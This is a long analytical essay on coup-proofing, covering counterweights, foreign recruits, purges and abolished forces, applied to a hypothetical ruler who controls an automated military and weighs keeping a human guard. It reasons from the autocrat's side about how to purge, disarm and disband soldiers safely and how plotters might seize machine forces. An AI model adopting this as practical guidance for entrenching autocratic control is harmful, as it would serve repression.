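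If the same figures held for coups by the controllers of machines, s − s′ would be about 0.16. With k at 2% a year, an invented number, the guard would be worth keeping only if c were below about 0.32% a year, or one successful coup by the guard in roughly 300 years. This limit is stricter than the one in the earlier example of machine failure, which was one coup in 227 years. But the two benefits add up, so a unit that protected the ruler against both dangers could be worth keeping with a c of up to about 0.76% a year.

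Matthews's figures can't show whether real guards meet that standard, because the estimate of how well guards prevent capture leaves out coups that the guards helped to plan. Leaving them out was sensible for Matthews's question, but it means Niger's guard would count as a success in 2021 and drop out of the comparison in 2023.

Matthews's findings are also in some tension with De Bruin's. Matthews found no significant relationship between the number of counterweights and coup success once the analysis accounted for whether the plotters had caught the ruler. This doesn't refute De Bruin, because counterweights may work partly by keeping the ruler free, and an analysis that holds capture constant would hide that part of their effect. Matthews also had fewer cases once counterweights were included. But the result does suggest that a ruler gains more from having the right force in the right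 place than from having many forces.

### Why plotters keep trying

De Bruin found no fewer coup attempts against rulers who counterbalanced, although lower odds of success should discourage plotters. Creating a new security force raised the odds of an attempt the following year.

*When to Expect a Coup D'État?* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt, 2016) organises theories about coups with a simple formula that helps to explain this. Plotters act when p × B + (1 − p) × C is worth more to them than leaving things as they are, where p is the chance of success, B the payoff from success and C the payoff from failure. Suppose B is 1, C is −1 and an officer values his present position at 0. He attempts a coup if p is 0.58, which makes it worth 0.16 to him, but not if p is 0.42, which makes it worth −0.16. But if the new guard convinces him that he is about to lose his command, and the value of his present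 position falls to −0.3, he will attempt it even at the lower odds.

Ghana's officers seem to have reasoned this way in 1966. President Kwame Nkrumah had been enlarging a presidential guard regiment and planning a popular militia, and army officers feared that he meant to abolish the army, as Erica De Bruin recounted in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020). While Nkrumah was on his way to Vietnam and the chief of defence staff was also abroad, Colonel Emmanuel Kotoka began moving troops towards the capital. The plotters quickly took the palace, the defence ministry, the radio station and the post office there. John Harlley, the police commissioner, later complained about the guard's modern weapons and accused Nkrumah of secretly deciding to replace the army with "a militia formed from fanatics".

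The type of force may matter. When De Bruin separated the data by type, new popular militias and new intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant relationship with that risk. The case studies fit this pattern only loosely. Sierra Leone and Cuba created paramilitary police without provoking a successful coup, but Ghana's trouble involved a guard as well as a planned militia. A human unit that watched the controllers of an automated force would be more like a guard than a militia, so the finding is mildly encouraging for the ruler. But using the rough figures above, even a guard that never rebelled would do more harm than good if it raised the number of coup attempts by more than about 39%.

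It is hard to say who would resent a human guard unit. The commanders of a large automated force have little reason to think that a few hundred guards will replace them. They might object to armed men standing over their staff, but that is a smaller grievance than the one Ghana's officers had. During the transition, the officers of the old human army would probably resent the automated force as a new rival that could get their army abolished.

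According to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin argued that new counterweights provoke coup attempts, but could not find evidence to confirm this over the alternative explanation that rulers already in danger are more likely both to create counterweights and to face a coup.

Later work makes the alternative more plausible. In *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, Kyzym (2024) compared how counterbalancing changed over time under dictators who had survived a failed coup and under those who had not. Failed coups led to more counterbalancing, as Kyzym illustrated with Sierra Leone and Turkey, and the effect was statistically significant but moderate. Gassebner and colleagues found that past coups are among the more reliable predictors of new ones. So some rulers may create a counterweight because of one coup attempt and then face another that would have happened anyway.

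Kyzym argues that dictators can fragment their forces without provoking retaliation by choosing when to do it. If that is right, a ruler with an automated force might not create a human guard until somebody had tried and failed to turn the machines against him. Waiting would be risky. Many ordinary coups fail, which gives their targets a chance to prepare for the next one, but a plotter who gains control of a whole automated force might succeed the first time.

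### The case against counterbalancing

Some scholars doubt that coup-proofing does much to prevent coups. Gassebner and colleagues tested 66 factors that earlier researchers had linked to coups, using monthly data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. They ran more than three million regressions, each with a different combination of factors. Slow economic growth, political instability and government repression reliably predicted coup attempts, but the characteristics of the military, including measures of coup-proofing, did not. The result for repression should worry a ruler who plans to use machines against the public, though it is only a correlation.

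The three warned that their test is so strict that failing it isn't evidence that a factor has no effect. They also studied only whether coups were attempted, not whether they succeeded. Gutmann, one of the three, later wrote in a review of De Bruin's book that this research had left him "unimpressed" with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups, and that De Bruin's findings agreed. The findings do agree about attempts, but De Bruin also found that attempts against counterbalancing rulers fail more often. The three researchers' study doesn't contradict that result, and Gutmann wanted to see how it changed with different measures of counterbalancing.

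*The Myth of Coup-proofing*, Albrecht's study of the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, is a more direct challenge. Coups there became less common over time, but a ruler's risk of losing power to one at some point during his time in office stayed constant, even in coup-proofed autocracies. If counterweights made coups fail more often and did nothing else, that risk should have been lower for rulers who had them. Perhaps the rulers who did the most coup-proofing had the most dangerous armies, or perhaps De Bruin's result is weaker in this region than elsewhere. Albrecht's data can't rule out the first explanation, so I would treat them as a reason to expect a modest benefit from a human unit rather than none.

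Albrecht also found that plotters in coup-proofed regimes tend to strike just after power has changed hands, or after a ruler has been in office so long that he is a lame duck. Both patterns could easily continue under automation, because a new ruler inherits programmers and commanders whom a predecessor chose, and a long-serving ruler employs people who are already thinking about his successor, even if his machines are perfectly obedient.

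Albrecht and Eibl (2018) argued that the best way to prevent a coup depends on whether the danger comes from elite officers or lower-ranking combat officers, because the two groups have different motives and opportunities. In Matthews's data, coups led by generals caught the ruler 69% of the time where there was no presidential guard and 39% of the time where there was one. The guards therefore helped against generals too, but generals remained more dangerous than other plotters. In an automated force, the equivalent of these generals would presumably be the commanders who could already issue valid orders.

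Coup-proofing often makes an army fight worse, and creating a counterweight also raises the risk of civil war. Coup attempts rarely turn into civil wars, but De Bruin found that an armed counterweight makes this more likely. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963, then a coup in 1965 that escalated into civil war. With machines, the length of the fighting would probably depend on how much of the automated force the plotters controlled. If they controlled all of it, they might defeat a human unit within an hour, but if the force split in half, fighting between the two halves could wreck the capital.

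### Would guards fight machines?

De Bruin's explanation of why counterweights work is more useful here than the averages. A counterweight could obstruct a coup by making it harder to organise, since the commanders of separate forces rarely meet and can't easily conspire. De Bruin found in the sixteen cases that this mattered less than the counterweight's own interest in resisting. Its members expect the new rulers to demote or disband them, because the ousted ruler might use them to return to power. The plotters can promise to keep the force, but its members have little reason to believe them. (Some rulers have strengthened this motive by recruiting foreigners, who can expect even less from a new regime.)

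The motive would partly carry over to a human unit in an automated state. A usurper who already controls the machines has little need for the old ruler's guards, so they would expect to lose their jobs. But they might expect the same from their current ruler, who also has machines and may be keeping human guards only out of caution. Guards who expect to be dismissed soon won't risk much to save him. The usurper may even have a use for them, since he will need protection from the operators and programmers who helped him to power.

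Guards with a motive to resist a coup also need a good enough chance of winning. Suppose they value keeping their posts at 1, being dismissed unharmed at 0.4, and death or prison at 0. They will fight if their chance of winning is above 40%. In an ordinary coup a small guard may have such a chance, partly because many other soldiers wait to see who is ahead before choosing a side. Machines carry out their orders without waiting, so the guards' chance against them could be much lower. If it is 5%, the guards will stand aside, even though they are certain to lose their jobs.

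The guards would fight at those odds only if surrender were nearly as bad as defeat. A sensible usurper would therefore offer them their lives and a pension. That offer is easier to believe than an offer to keep them armed, because a usurper has little to gain from killing people who are no longer a threat. De Bruin's mechanism depends on plotters being unable to make a believable promise, but plotters with overwhelming force might be able to make one good enough for the guards to surrender.

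For these reasons I doubt a human unit would defend a ruler in open battle against the whole automated force. It would be more useful where it could stop the plotters without having to defeat the machines.

### The ruler, the control room and the switches

Two coups that Matthews compares show how much a ruler's safety depends on where his guards are. In November 1960 rebels in Saigon seized the broadcasting stations and army headquarters and closed the airport, but President Ngo Dinh Diem's guards drove them back from the palace with gunfire. Diem's staff called for help, two loyal divisions arrived, and the coup collapsed. In Bangladesh, President Mujib had built a well-paid militia of 30,000 people to balance the army but had no presidential guard. When two battalions attacked at dawn in August 1975, some soldiers killed Mujib in his home while others besieged the militia in its bases.

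Diem's guards held out until others could defeat the coup. Guards could help a ruler with an automated force in the same way only if someone else were able to defeat the plotters. No help would come if the plotters controlled every machine, but if the ruler had divided the machines between two control centres with different staff and software, the half that the plotters didn't control could be sent to the palace. A small human guard is therefore more useful to a ruler who has also split the automated force.

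Protecting the ruler himself would matter even more if the machines accepted major orders only with his personal authorisation. Plotters would then need to capture him alive, and a guard that could hide or evacuate him might defeat them without fighting. If a programmer had already built a way around the authorisation, the plotters would not need the ruler, and capturing him would mainly discourage his supporters.

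Guards in the control room have a different advantage, because they face the operators rather than the machines. But they have to recognise a treacherous order and act before it goes out, which may give them minutes or seconds. An operator who sends patrols towards the palace during a riot could be trying to rescue the ruler or to arrest him. The ruler would also have to keep armed machines away from the building, or the plotters could start by ordering them to remove the guards.

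The guards could also cut the electricity. This would quickly stop remotely operated machines if their control centre had no other supply, but machines that ran on batteries and chose their own routes would keep going until their batteries ran out. A ruler who gave the guards control of the electricity as protection against the operators would also let the guards choose when to cause an outage, and a coup by the guards would have its best chance during one.

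Cutting communications has a similar drawback. It would keep the plotters from sending new orders, but the ruler couldn't send any either, and machines already on their way to the palace might continue. Designers could make the machines halt whenever they lost contact, but then a foreign army with good jamming equipment could halt them too.

Controlling the links would help most against a supplier. If the guards held the place where software updates entered the country's network, they could block an update that the ruler's engineers believed to be hostile. But they could do nothing about code already inside the machines, and they couldn't arrest the supplier's staff if those staff were in another country.

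## What happened when rulers replaced or abolished forces they distrusted?

No ruler has replaced an army with machines, so there is no record of what happens to the soldiers afterwards. But many rulers have replaced soldiers they distrusted with people who seemed more obedient, or bought equipment that let fewer soldiers do more, and a few have abolished a force. Their choice was much like that of a ruler deciding what to do with a human fallback unit, except that every substitute they had still depended on people.

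### Foreigners and armoured vehicles

Rulers have long recruited foreigners for some of the reasons that might lead them to buy machines. A foreign soldier has no relatives in the crowd and no political following in the country, so he may be readier to fire on protesters and has little hope of ruling after a coup. Mehrl and Escribà-Folch (2023), in *The dictator’s legionnaires*, used data on autocracies from 1946 to 2010 to test whether such soldiers protect dictators. They counted a country as recruiting foreigners if it had an open policy of doing so for at least six months, brought in at least 100 people under that policy and did not limit it to foreigners of the country's own ethnic group. They excluded mercenaries and contractors outside the regular forces.

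Coup attempts occurred in 6.2% of the 4,162 country-years in the study. Where foreigners served, the yearly chance of an attempt was 3.4 to 4.1 percentage points lower, depending on the statistical model. Mass uprisings began in 3.6% of country-years and were about 2.7 percentage points less likely where foreigners served. Without control variables, the difference for uprisings was smaller and not statistically significant. Coup attempts were also less likely to succeed where foreigners served.

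Uganda under Idi Amin is one example. Foreigners eventually made up about three-quarters of his army. In 1974 discontented officers launched a coup and captured Kampala, but several units with foreign commanders refused to join them. Amin's personal guard, under an officer from Zaire, and the Marine Regiment, under a Sudanese officer, then helped defeat the coup. But the foreigners couldn't stop Tanzania's army, which drove Amin out in 1979.

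The data record only whether a country recruited foreigners, so a hundred palace guards count the same as ten thousand infantry. In some of the additional tests, the results were no longer significant at the usual 5% level. Mehrl and Escribà-Folch also did not settle why so few rulers recruit foreigners when it seems to work so well. Perhaps local officers would resist it, so that mainly rulers who are already strong can do it. Their strength may then explain part of the difference in coups.

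This explanation for foreigners' loyalty applies only partly to machines. Machines have even fewer ties to the population than foreigners do. But foreigners are also loyal because they expect to lose their jobs, or worse, if the ruler falls, and a machine has no job to lose. A ruler might therefore have better reason to recruit foreigners for the fallback unit than to treat their record as evidence that machines would be loyal.

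Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues (2022), in *How Mechanization Shapes Coups*, found fewer coup attempts in countries whose armies had more armoured vehicles per soldier. Their data cover most of the world from 1979 to 2019. They estimated that a country with no armoured vehicles had a 3.5% chance of a coup attempt in a given year, compared with 1.8% for a country with about three vehicles per 100 ground soldiers, which is a fairly high level. The number of vehicles made no difference to whether an attempt succeeded.

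Choulis and colleagues preferred the explanation that armour deters coups by making a badly coordinated one much bloodier. Plotters have to work in secret, so they seldom know how many other units will join them. If they guess wrong, tank crews may end up killing each other in the middle of the capital. Armoured columns are also hard to hide, usually start from bases outside the city and are easy to block in its streets. During the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, civilians stood at the gates of some bases and kept the tanks inside. Another possible explanation is that new equipment keeps officers happy, which is why the political scientist Samuel Huntington advised new democracies to give their soldiers "toys". But the link between armour and fewer coups held when Choulis and colleagues controlled for military spending.

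If this explanation is right, automation could remove some of the protection against coups. Officers hesitate partly because their comrades would die, and a battle between unmanned vehicles would kill no crews. The people who control an automated force might then be more willing than tank commanders to risk a coup.

Choulis and colleagues also suggested that infantry may be better suited to a coup than armour, because it can move secretly and is often based in the city. In Ghana in 1966, the plotters sent infantry against the president's residence to avoid detection. A fallback unit guarding a palace would probably also be infantry based in the city.

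The researchers had no data on which units held the armoured vehicles, so they could not directly compare countries that gave them to a loyal guard with countries that gave them to every unit. They also cited earlier research in which mechanised armies did worse against insurgents, and concluded that governments that invest in armour may be exchanging one danger for another. A ruler who automated might make a similar exchange if the machines were good at stopping soldiers but bad at finding rebels.

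Foreign guards and tank crews are still people and can refuse orders. Choulis and colleagues measured what happens when armies have more vehicles per soldier, but every vehicle in their data needed a crew. Extending their trend to an army with almost no soldiers would go far beyond the evidence.

Armed drones are closer to an automated force, although people flew them remotely in the years with good data. In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) found that autocracies and democracies were both more likely to develop armed drones than regimes that mix features of the two. Territorial disputes and terrorism made countries more likely to seek drones of any kind, and technological capacity strongly predicted which countries obtained the most advanced ones.

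The two researchers suggested that autocracies and democracies each have their own incentives to acquire drones. The result for autocracies would fit Horowitz's earlier argument that autocrats like weapons that reduce their reliance on people. But democracies stood out as well, which would be odd if fear of soldiers were the main reason for buying drones, since democracies have much less to fear from their armies. The result also doesn't show what any particular autocrat was thinking, and a drone that attacks rebels in a border province does little to replace palace guards.

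### Abolishing a force

Rulers who abolish a force take a greater risk than those who recruit foreigners or buy tanks, because they have to survive the reaction of armed people who are about to lose their positions. The four abolitions below went very differently depending on whether the ruler had a substitute ready.

The Ottoman Janissaries began as something like foreign recruits. From the late fourteenth century the sultans took Christian boys from the Balkans, converted them to Islam and raised them as household troops. By the early seventeenth century the corps had become a privileged hereditary class. Its payroll grew from 20,000 names in 1575 to 135,000 in 1826, though many of the men listed weren't soldiers. Sultans who tried to reduce its power risked deposition or death. A ruler who fills a fallback unit with outsiders should therefore expect them to acquire families and interests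 of their own eventually, although this took generations with the Janissaries.

Sultan Selim III openly tried to build a replacement for the Janissaries, the New Order army, which he had organised after a heavy defeat by Russia. In 1806 he tried to set up barracks for it in the Balkans, but Janissary garrisons and local magnates forced the army to retreat, and he lost his throne in May 1807. Mahmud II, who became sultan in 1808, was more patient. According to EBSCO, he worked until 1826 to isolate the Janissaries, won the support of religious leaders and created an artillery corps trained in Western methods.

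In 1826 Mahmud told the Janissaries that he was forming a new army. They mutinied, as some historians think he intended, and on 15 June his artillery set their barracks on fire. Thousands of them died in the fighting and the executions that followed. Mahmud abolished the corps on 17 June, before he had organised the modern army meant to replace it (Levy 1971, *The Officer Corps in Sultan Mahmud II's New Ottoman Army, 1826-39*). Recruitment was the hardest problem at that stage, though Levy thought Mahmud did not realise it.

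Mahmud's artillery could destroy the Janissaries but could not replace them as an army. The empire was almost defenceless for a time, and in October Russia took advantage of this to impose a treaty. Mahmud also felt unsafe at home. Even after officials reported that the barracks had burned, he ordered his ministers to sleep in tents in a palace courtyard and had artillerymen guard the gates. Many former Janissaries in the provinces later joined movements against the government.

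*Rethinking Vaka-i Hayriye (the Auspicious Event)*, a thesis from Bilkent University in Turkey, argues that the Janissaries had strong ties to both elite and ordinary people who rejected the state's new policies, and that the government wanted to eliminate this opposition. The thesis disputes official accounts, which presented the corps as a gang of corrupt soldiers whom the state had to destroy for everybody's good. On that view, Mahmud was removing an obstacle to his policies as well as a danger to his life. A ruler with automated forces could have the same two motives for disbanding a human unit.

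Burkina Faso's interim government was much less careful than Mahmud. On 14 September 2015, an official reform commission recommended disbanding the presidential security regiment, a force of about 1,300 that had protected President Blaise Compaoré until a popular uprising drove him out the year before. Two days later, soldiers from the regiment burst into a cabinet meeting and seized the interim president and prime minister. General Gilbert Diendéré, long Compaoré's closest military aide, then announced he was in charge.

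The regular army was already available as a substitute for the regiment. It was much larger but not as well equipped. Crowds protested, army units drove to the capital, and the interim president was back in office within about a week. The government abolished the regiment on 25 September. Some of its soldiers refused to disarm, and a few days later the army attacked their barracks. The coup narrowly counts as failed under Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule.

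The regiment's reaction illustrates the danger, described earlier, that announcing a disbandment will provoke a coup. The abolition's effect on the country's security is harder to judge. Burkina Faso held an election that November. Jihadists attacked the capital in January 2016, and soldiers overthrew two governments in 2022. The officer who led the first of those coups had once served in the regiment. Losing some of its best-trained soldiers may have weakened the country, but the insurgency was already spreading from Mali, and the army's losses to it were a major grievance behind the coups.

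President Jean-Bertrand Aristide could abolish Haiti's army because foreign troops were protecting him and its soldiers had no realistic chance of resisting. Haitian soldiers had overthrown him in 1991, and an American-led force of about 20,000 restored him in October 1994. In 1995 he disbanded the army of about 7,000 and began replacing it with a new police force, while United Nations peacekeepers helped keep order.

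Many of the former soldiers kept their weapons, and they complained for years about lost pay and pensions. In February 2004, after the peacekeepers had gone, a rebel force that included former soldiers captured much of northern Haiti. The police could not stop it, and Aristide left the country at the end of the month. A later government began to rebuild the army in 2017.

When the peacekeepers left, Aristide was in roughly the position of a ruler who has disbanded the human unit and then loses the machines. His case also suggests that disbanded soldiers may join the outsiders, a risk that the yearly calculation in an earlier section left out. In that example, outsiders had an even chance of toppling an unguarded ruler during a machine failure. If former soldiers raise this to 60%, the ruler's yearly risk without the unit is 1.2% instead of 1%, and the unit is worth keeping as long as its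 chance of a successful coup in normal times is below 0.64% a year, instead of 0.44%. Decent pensions would presumably reduce the risk of soldiers joining the outsiders, and a ruler with only a few hundred soldiers could provide them cheaply.

Costa Rica's abolition of its army is the most admired of the four cases and the least like the others. José Figueres announced it on 1 December 1948, after his forces had defeated the army in a civil war that spring. His government still had police and could call on the volunteers who had fought for him. Exiles invaded from Nicaragua within days, but the invasion failed after the Organization of American States intervened.

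Figueres wanted to spend the army's budget on other things, such as schools, and he handed over power in November 1949. A leader who plans to leave office has less use for a palace guard and may want to deny his successors an army. A new constitution banned a permanent army, and no coup has removed a Costa Rican government since. But the country still had enough armed people for an attempt in April 1949, when Figueres's own security minister tried to overthrow him. The case is good evidence that a country can do without an army if it has allies abroad and its leaders accept elections, but much weaker evidence about an autocrat who means to stay in power and expects his own people to rise against him.

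### Cases that nobody remembers

Nobody seems to have counted how often rulers disband forces they distrust, merge them into others or keep them. De Bruin's data on security forces might be a good place to start, since they follow forces over time. The famous abolitions are a biased sample. Historians remember the Janissaries because their end was so violent, but a guard battalion quietly merged into the army may be recorded only in an official gazette. Historians are also unlikely to write about units that rulers distrusted but kept.

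The four abolitions above also leave out failed attempts, which people remember as coups. Two sultans, Selim III and Mahmud, seriously tried to replace the Janissaries, and Selim lost his throne. Without cases like his, it would seem that rulers who try to remove a force always succeed.

These cases are better evidence about whether a ruler could disband a human fallback unit than about whether doing so would be wise. Each government had other people who could take over at least some of the abolished force's work. Machines can't take over the work of a fallback unit, so a ruler who disbanded it would have to find other armed people or go without a fallback.

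Mahmud accepted a period of weakness against Russia to get rid of soldiers who threatened him at home, and a ruler who disbands a fallback unit would be making a similar trade. But this is only one case, and the Janissaries had helped to overthrow Mahmud's predecessors and had nearly got him killed. A ruler whose human unit had never rebelled would have less reason to take such a risk.

### The safest time to purge

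Dismissing a single powerful officer can be as risky as disbanding a unit. In Uganda, President Milton Obote tried to undermine Idi Amin, his army commander, and Amin overthrew him in 1971. In Pakistan in 1999, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Musharraf's supporters refused to obey the new chief, and within 17 hours they had arrested Sharif and taken the main state buildings. In Guinea-Bissau in 1998, President João Bernardo Vieira dismissed his chief of staff and promptly faced a rebellion.

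Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argued that rulers purge their officers when the danger of a coup is temporarily low, because they can get away with it then. Many scholars have instead expected purges when the danger is highest, since rulers have the most need for them at that point.

Sudduth's formal model has two periods. In the first, the ruler decides how much to weaken the officers. They see what he is doing and can attempt a coup at once, with a chance of success p₁. If they wait, the purge takes effect, and their chance in the second period is p₂/(1 + e), where p₂ is what it would have been without a purge and e is the size of the purge. They wait as long as this is at least p₁. The largest purge they will tolerate is therefore:

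e = p₂/p₁ − 1

Suppose a coup by the officers has a 10% chance of success now, and that chance would recover to 30% later. The ruler can carry out a purge that cuts the later chance to 10%. The officers accept it because a coup now would have no better chance, so their temporary weakness becomes permanent. But if their chance is better now than it will be later, no purge is safe, and in the model they attempt a coup even if the ruler doesn't purge them.

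That last case applies to officers who are watching machines replace them. Each improvement in the machines makes a later coup less likely to succeed, so the officers have a reason to act early. Sudduth noted that a ruler might pay them not to rebel, but that such bargains break down when the shift in power is large and fast. A slow transition would therefore be safer for the ruler than a quick one. On this reasoning, announcing that the army is obsolete would be most dangerous before the machines replacing it can defend the ruler.

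The situation changes once the machines are reliable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the officers of a human unit now have a 2% chance of success while the machines are working, but would have a 60% chance during a grave failure, which happens in one year out of fifty. Their overall chance next year is then about 3.2%. Because the officers can hope for a failure, their weakness is temporary in Sudduth's sense, and the ruler can cut their future chances by a little over a third without provoking them.

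Disbanding the unit would take away all of those chances. In the model, the officers would then attempt a coup even with a 2% chance of success, because they would have nothing to lose. Real officers usually have something to lose, and if a pension and a quiet life are worth even 5% as much to them as ruling the country, they should accept disbandment. So a ruler whose machines have just become reliable could probably disband the unit safely if the soldiers believed he would keep paying their pensions.

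Whether the ruler should abolish the unit would still depend, as in the earlier calculation, on whether he feared the soldiers or the outsiders more during a failure. If he feared the outsiders more, he would keep the unit as insurance, perhaps after using the safe moment to replace its commander.

The evidence for Sudduth's argument comes from 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003. They purged military or security officials in 320 of 3,200 leader-years. Leaders who had taken power in a coup faced a lower risk of being overthrown in another for roughly their first three years, and were more likely than other leaders to purge officers for roughly their first six. Sudduth argues that a successful coup reveals how many armed people support the new ruler, which discourages potential challengers. Gaafar Nimeiry, who had seized power in Sudan in 1969, dismissed three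 of the officers who had helped him. One of them attempted a coup, but it failed when other officers refused to join.

Leaders who had come to power in other ways showed the reverse pattern. Their risk was highest at the start, when they purged least. In general, when a leader's risk of losing power in a coup fell below the usual level for the country, purges became more likely and reached higher ranks. Sudduth estimated that risk statistically because nobody can observe it directly. *Coup risk, coup-proofing and leader survival* (Sudduth, 2017) used a different estimate, combining several signs of the military's willingness and ability to stage a coup, and again found that leaders did less coup-proofing when the risk was higher.

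If rulers recruit foreigners when they are already safe, they would suffer fewer coups afterwards even if the foreigners did nothing, so Mehrl and Escribà-Folch's result needs more caution. The researchers controlled for many differences between regimes, including how far the ruler had concentrated power, but a ruler knows things about his officers that are not in any dataset.

### After a failed coup

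Sudduth, writing as Koga (2013), argued in the dissertation *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* that a failed coup can also give the ruler a safe moment. The plotters have revealed themselves, and officers who stayed out of the plot have seen it fail. The dissertation set out an earlier version of Sudduth's theory.

Dictators who survived a coup attempt tended to tighten their personal control, according to data on 139 failed coups in dictatorships between 1946 and 2010. Personal rule was scored from 0 to 1, based on factors such as whether the ruler personally controls the security forces, promotes officers for loyalty and has created his own paramilitary force. The average score rose by 0.06 in a year when the ruler survived a coup attempt and by only 0.009 in a year without one. Most of the change was in control of the security forces rather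 than of the ruling party. Failed assassination attempts and the outbreak of civil war didn't have a similarly strong effect, so the cause is probably something particular to coups and not just the ruler's fear.

The Janissary corps was abolished two days after it revolted, and Burkina Faso's regiment was abolished nine days after its soldiers seized the cabinet. A human unit that tried to seize power during a machine failure, and was still fighting when the machines came back, could therefore expect the ruler to abolish it. A unit that stayed loyal during a failure would be in a better position, because the ruler would have seen it stay loyal when it had a chance to revolt, which years of good behaviour under working machines could not show. But the ruler might also realise how much he had depended on the unit and decide never to do so again.

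Rulers who survive coups often keep the army but take away its ability to act. In Sierra Leone in March 1971, the army commander joined a coup attempt against Siaka Stevens, which collapsed when other officers turned on the commander. Within days Stevens had 200 to 300 soldiers from neighbouring Guinea to protect him, and he paid his own soldiers to accept the Guineans and give up their weapons. Less than two weeks after the coup attempt he proposed a new paramilitary force, and he stayed in power until he retired in 1985.

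In December 1967, rebel officers in Algeria sent tanks towards the capital, but loyal police and air force units stopped them. Houari Boumédiène, the country's ruler, then let the army keep its weapons but abolished its general staff and took over many of the staff's duties himself. This left the officers without an institution of their own through which to act together.

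## Can a ruler keep a human unit but make it harmless?

Stevens and Boumédiène kept their soldiers but made it harder for them to act together. A ruler with an automated force could treat a human fallback unit the same way. He could lock up its ammunition, post it far from the capital, keep changing its commanders, recruit it from a favoured group, plant informers in it or keep it very small. Rulers have tried all of these on ordinary armies, so there is evidence about how each one affects coups and soldiers who later have to fight. The effect on fighting matters especially for a unit kept for emergencies.

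### Morocco after two coup attempts

On 10 July 1971 about 1,500 cadets attacked King Hassan II's palace at Skhirat during his birthday party and held him for more than two hours. They went over to the king's side after their leader died and they ran out of ammunition, according to the CIA's *National Intelligence Survey 48; Morocco; Armed Forces* (1973). At the trials, most of the evidence supported the defendants' claims that they had only followed orders or had thought they were going to protect the king. If a ruler's machines failed, soldiers would more easily believe they were being sent to protect him, because he might really need rescuing and they would have few ways to check.

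General Mohamed Oufkir crushed the revolt, and Hassan made him defence minister with wide powers over the armed forces. In February 1972 the CIA's *A Rough Future for Morocco's King Hassan* noted that Oufkir had shown no inclination to move against the king, but mentioned reports that he doubted the monarchy would last. That August, air force jets fired on Hassan's plane as he flew home from Paris, and the government named Oufkir as the mastermind.

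Hassan then weakened his armed forces. He abolished the posts of defence minister and chief of staff, took command himself and put his personal pilot in charge of the air force, as Time reported that year. The Elcano Royal Institute's *The Role of the Royal Armed Forces (FAR) in Modern Morocco* adds that he froze promotions until 1984, cut back manoeuvres and kept weapons and ammunition in depots guarded by the Royal Gendarmerie, a separate armed police force. He also broke up the army's infantry and armoured brigades and moved their units to bases around the country.

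The gendarmerie had about 3,500 men and the army 49,000, but a small force can restrain a large one that has little ammunition. The CIA survey found that army units held no standard load of ammunition and would have to requisition it from the main depots in an emergency. It described this as a supply weakness and did not suggest that anyone had planned it.

Hassan stayed on the throne until his death in 1999. His controls were probably only part of the reason, because from 1975 a war in Western Sahara kept much of the army busy far from the palace. Officers could also get rich there. Al-Bab's *Wikileaks* (2010) summarises a 2008 American embassy cable that described a possible bargain in which officers who stayed loyal could profit from corruption. Most of the army was still in the far south in 2008, and no troops could move without the king's approval.

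The war also showed that the controls made the forces less effective. Officers had to arrange a formal meeting with the king whenever they wanted to set up an operation, according to the Elcano Royal Institute. Dean, in a 1986 study for Air University, the US Air Force's education centre, found that direct control from Rabat, the capital, needlessly delayed the launch of aircraft against guerrilla attacks. In 1980, with guerrillas fighting inside Morocco itself, Hassan put one general in charge of all forces in the south and loosened Rabat's control of the aircraft. The army and air force began to work together, and air strikes did the guerrillas serious damage. New equipment and extra men arrived in the same period, so looser control explains only part of the improvement.

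Hassan relaxed his grip after about five years of war. A ruler whose machines have failed might have a day.

### Armies without supplies

Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict*, cited Sierra Leone as a country where the regular army withered while money and weapons went to President Stevens's own paramilitary force. This worked well for Stevens, but his successor, Joseph Momoh, inherited a weak army. Rebels invaded from Liberia in 1991, and the next year soldiers angry about pay and supplies at the front overthrew Momoh. A ruler who expects the machines to fail once in fifty years might also let the human unit wither and leave the consequences to a successor.

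Some evidence suggests that keeping soldiers poor protects a ruler. Sudduth's review cites studies in which coups were more likely to succeed where military spending was higher. But shortages can also give soldiers a reason to rebel. Mali's 2012 coup grew out of a mutiny by soldiers who complained that the government wasn't giving them enough to fight the rebels, a charge President Amadou Toumani Touré denied. The members of a fallback unit might learn how little ammunition they had only when the machines stopped working and a crowd was approaching. It would be dangerous for the ruler if they lost faith in him then.

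### Commanders, training and informers

Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, compared how rulers handle promotion, training, command and information. A ruler preparing for a conventional war promotes good officers, trains them hard, lets them make decisions in the field and encourages them to share what they know. A ruler who fears a coup tends to do the reverse. Talmadge argued that such rulers see skilled officers as a threat and often hold them back on purpose. Earlier scholars had suggested that these rulers would encourage military expertise, because skilled officers would understand how risky a coup is.

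South Vietnam's rulers weakened their own army to make it less of a threat to them, even while fighting for their country's survival. In the first half of 1969, 66% of the army's manoeuvre battalions did no training at all, and only 4% trained for a month or more. The United States was offering the resources for training, so a lack of resources doesn't explain this. Presidents Ngo Dinh Diem and Nguyen Van Thieu often moved commanders, which kept them from building a personal following but also from winning their troops' full support. The airborne forces, marines and rangers each had a separate chain of command so that the president could use one against another. Diem's secret party had so many informers among senior officers' staffs that some generals hesitated to plan real operations with their own staffs.

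These measures did not save Diem, whose generals overthrew him in November 1963. They might have delayed the coup, or stopped others that nobody knows about, but a ruler can accept all the drawbacks of such controls and still be overthrown.

Changing commanders often would be particularly harmful in a fallback unit. If communications were down, its commander would need soldiers who trusted him enough to act on his word alone. But the same trust would let him lead them against the ruler.

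Recruiting from a favoured ethnic or religious group may make the soldiers more loyal, but people kept out of the unit may join a rebellion, and some will bring military experience. Powell recounts political scientist Philip Roessler's finding that African rulers who purged ethnic rivals from government faced fewer coup attempts by those groups but more insurgencies.

Cutting a human unit's size could reduce its usefulness faster than its danger. Political scientist Naunihal Singh, quoted in War on the Rocks' *Training the Man on Horseback*, argues that coups depend less on military strength than on coordinating what people expect to happen. If he is right, fifty soldiers who seize the ruler and the means of addressing the public could carry out a coup, especially when the machines are down and few other armed people are nearby. The same fifty soldiers would have much more trouble holding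 a government district against a large crowd for three days.

### The trouble with distance

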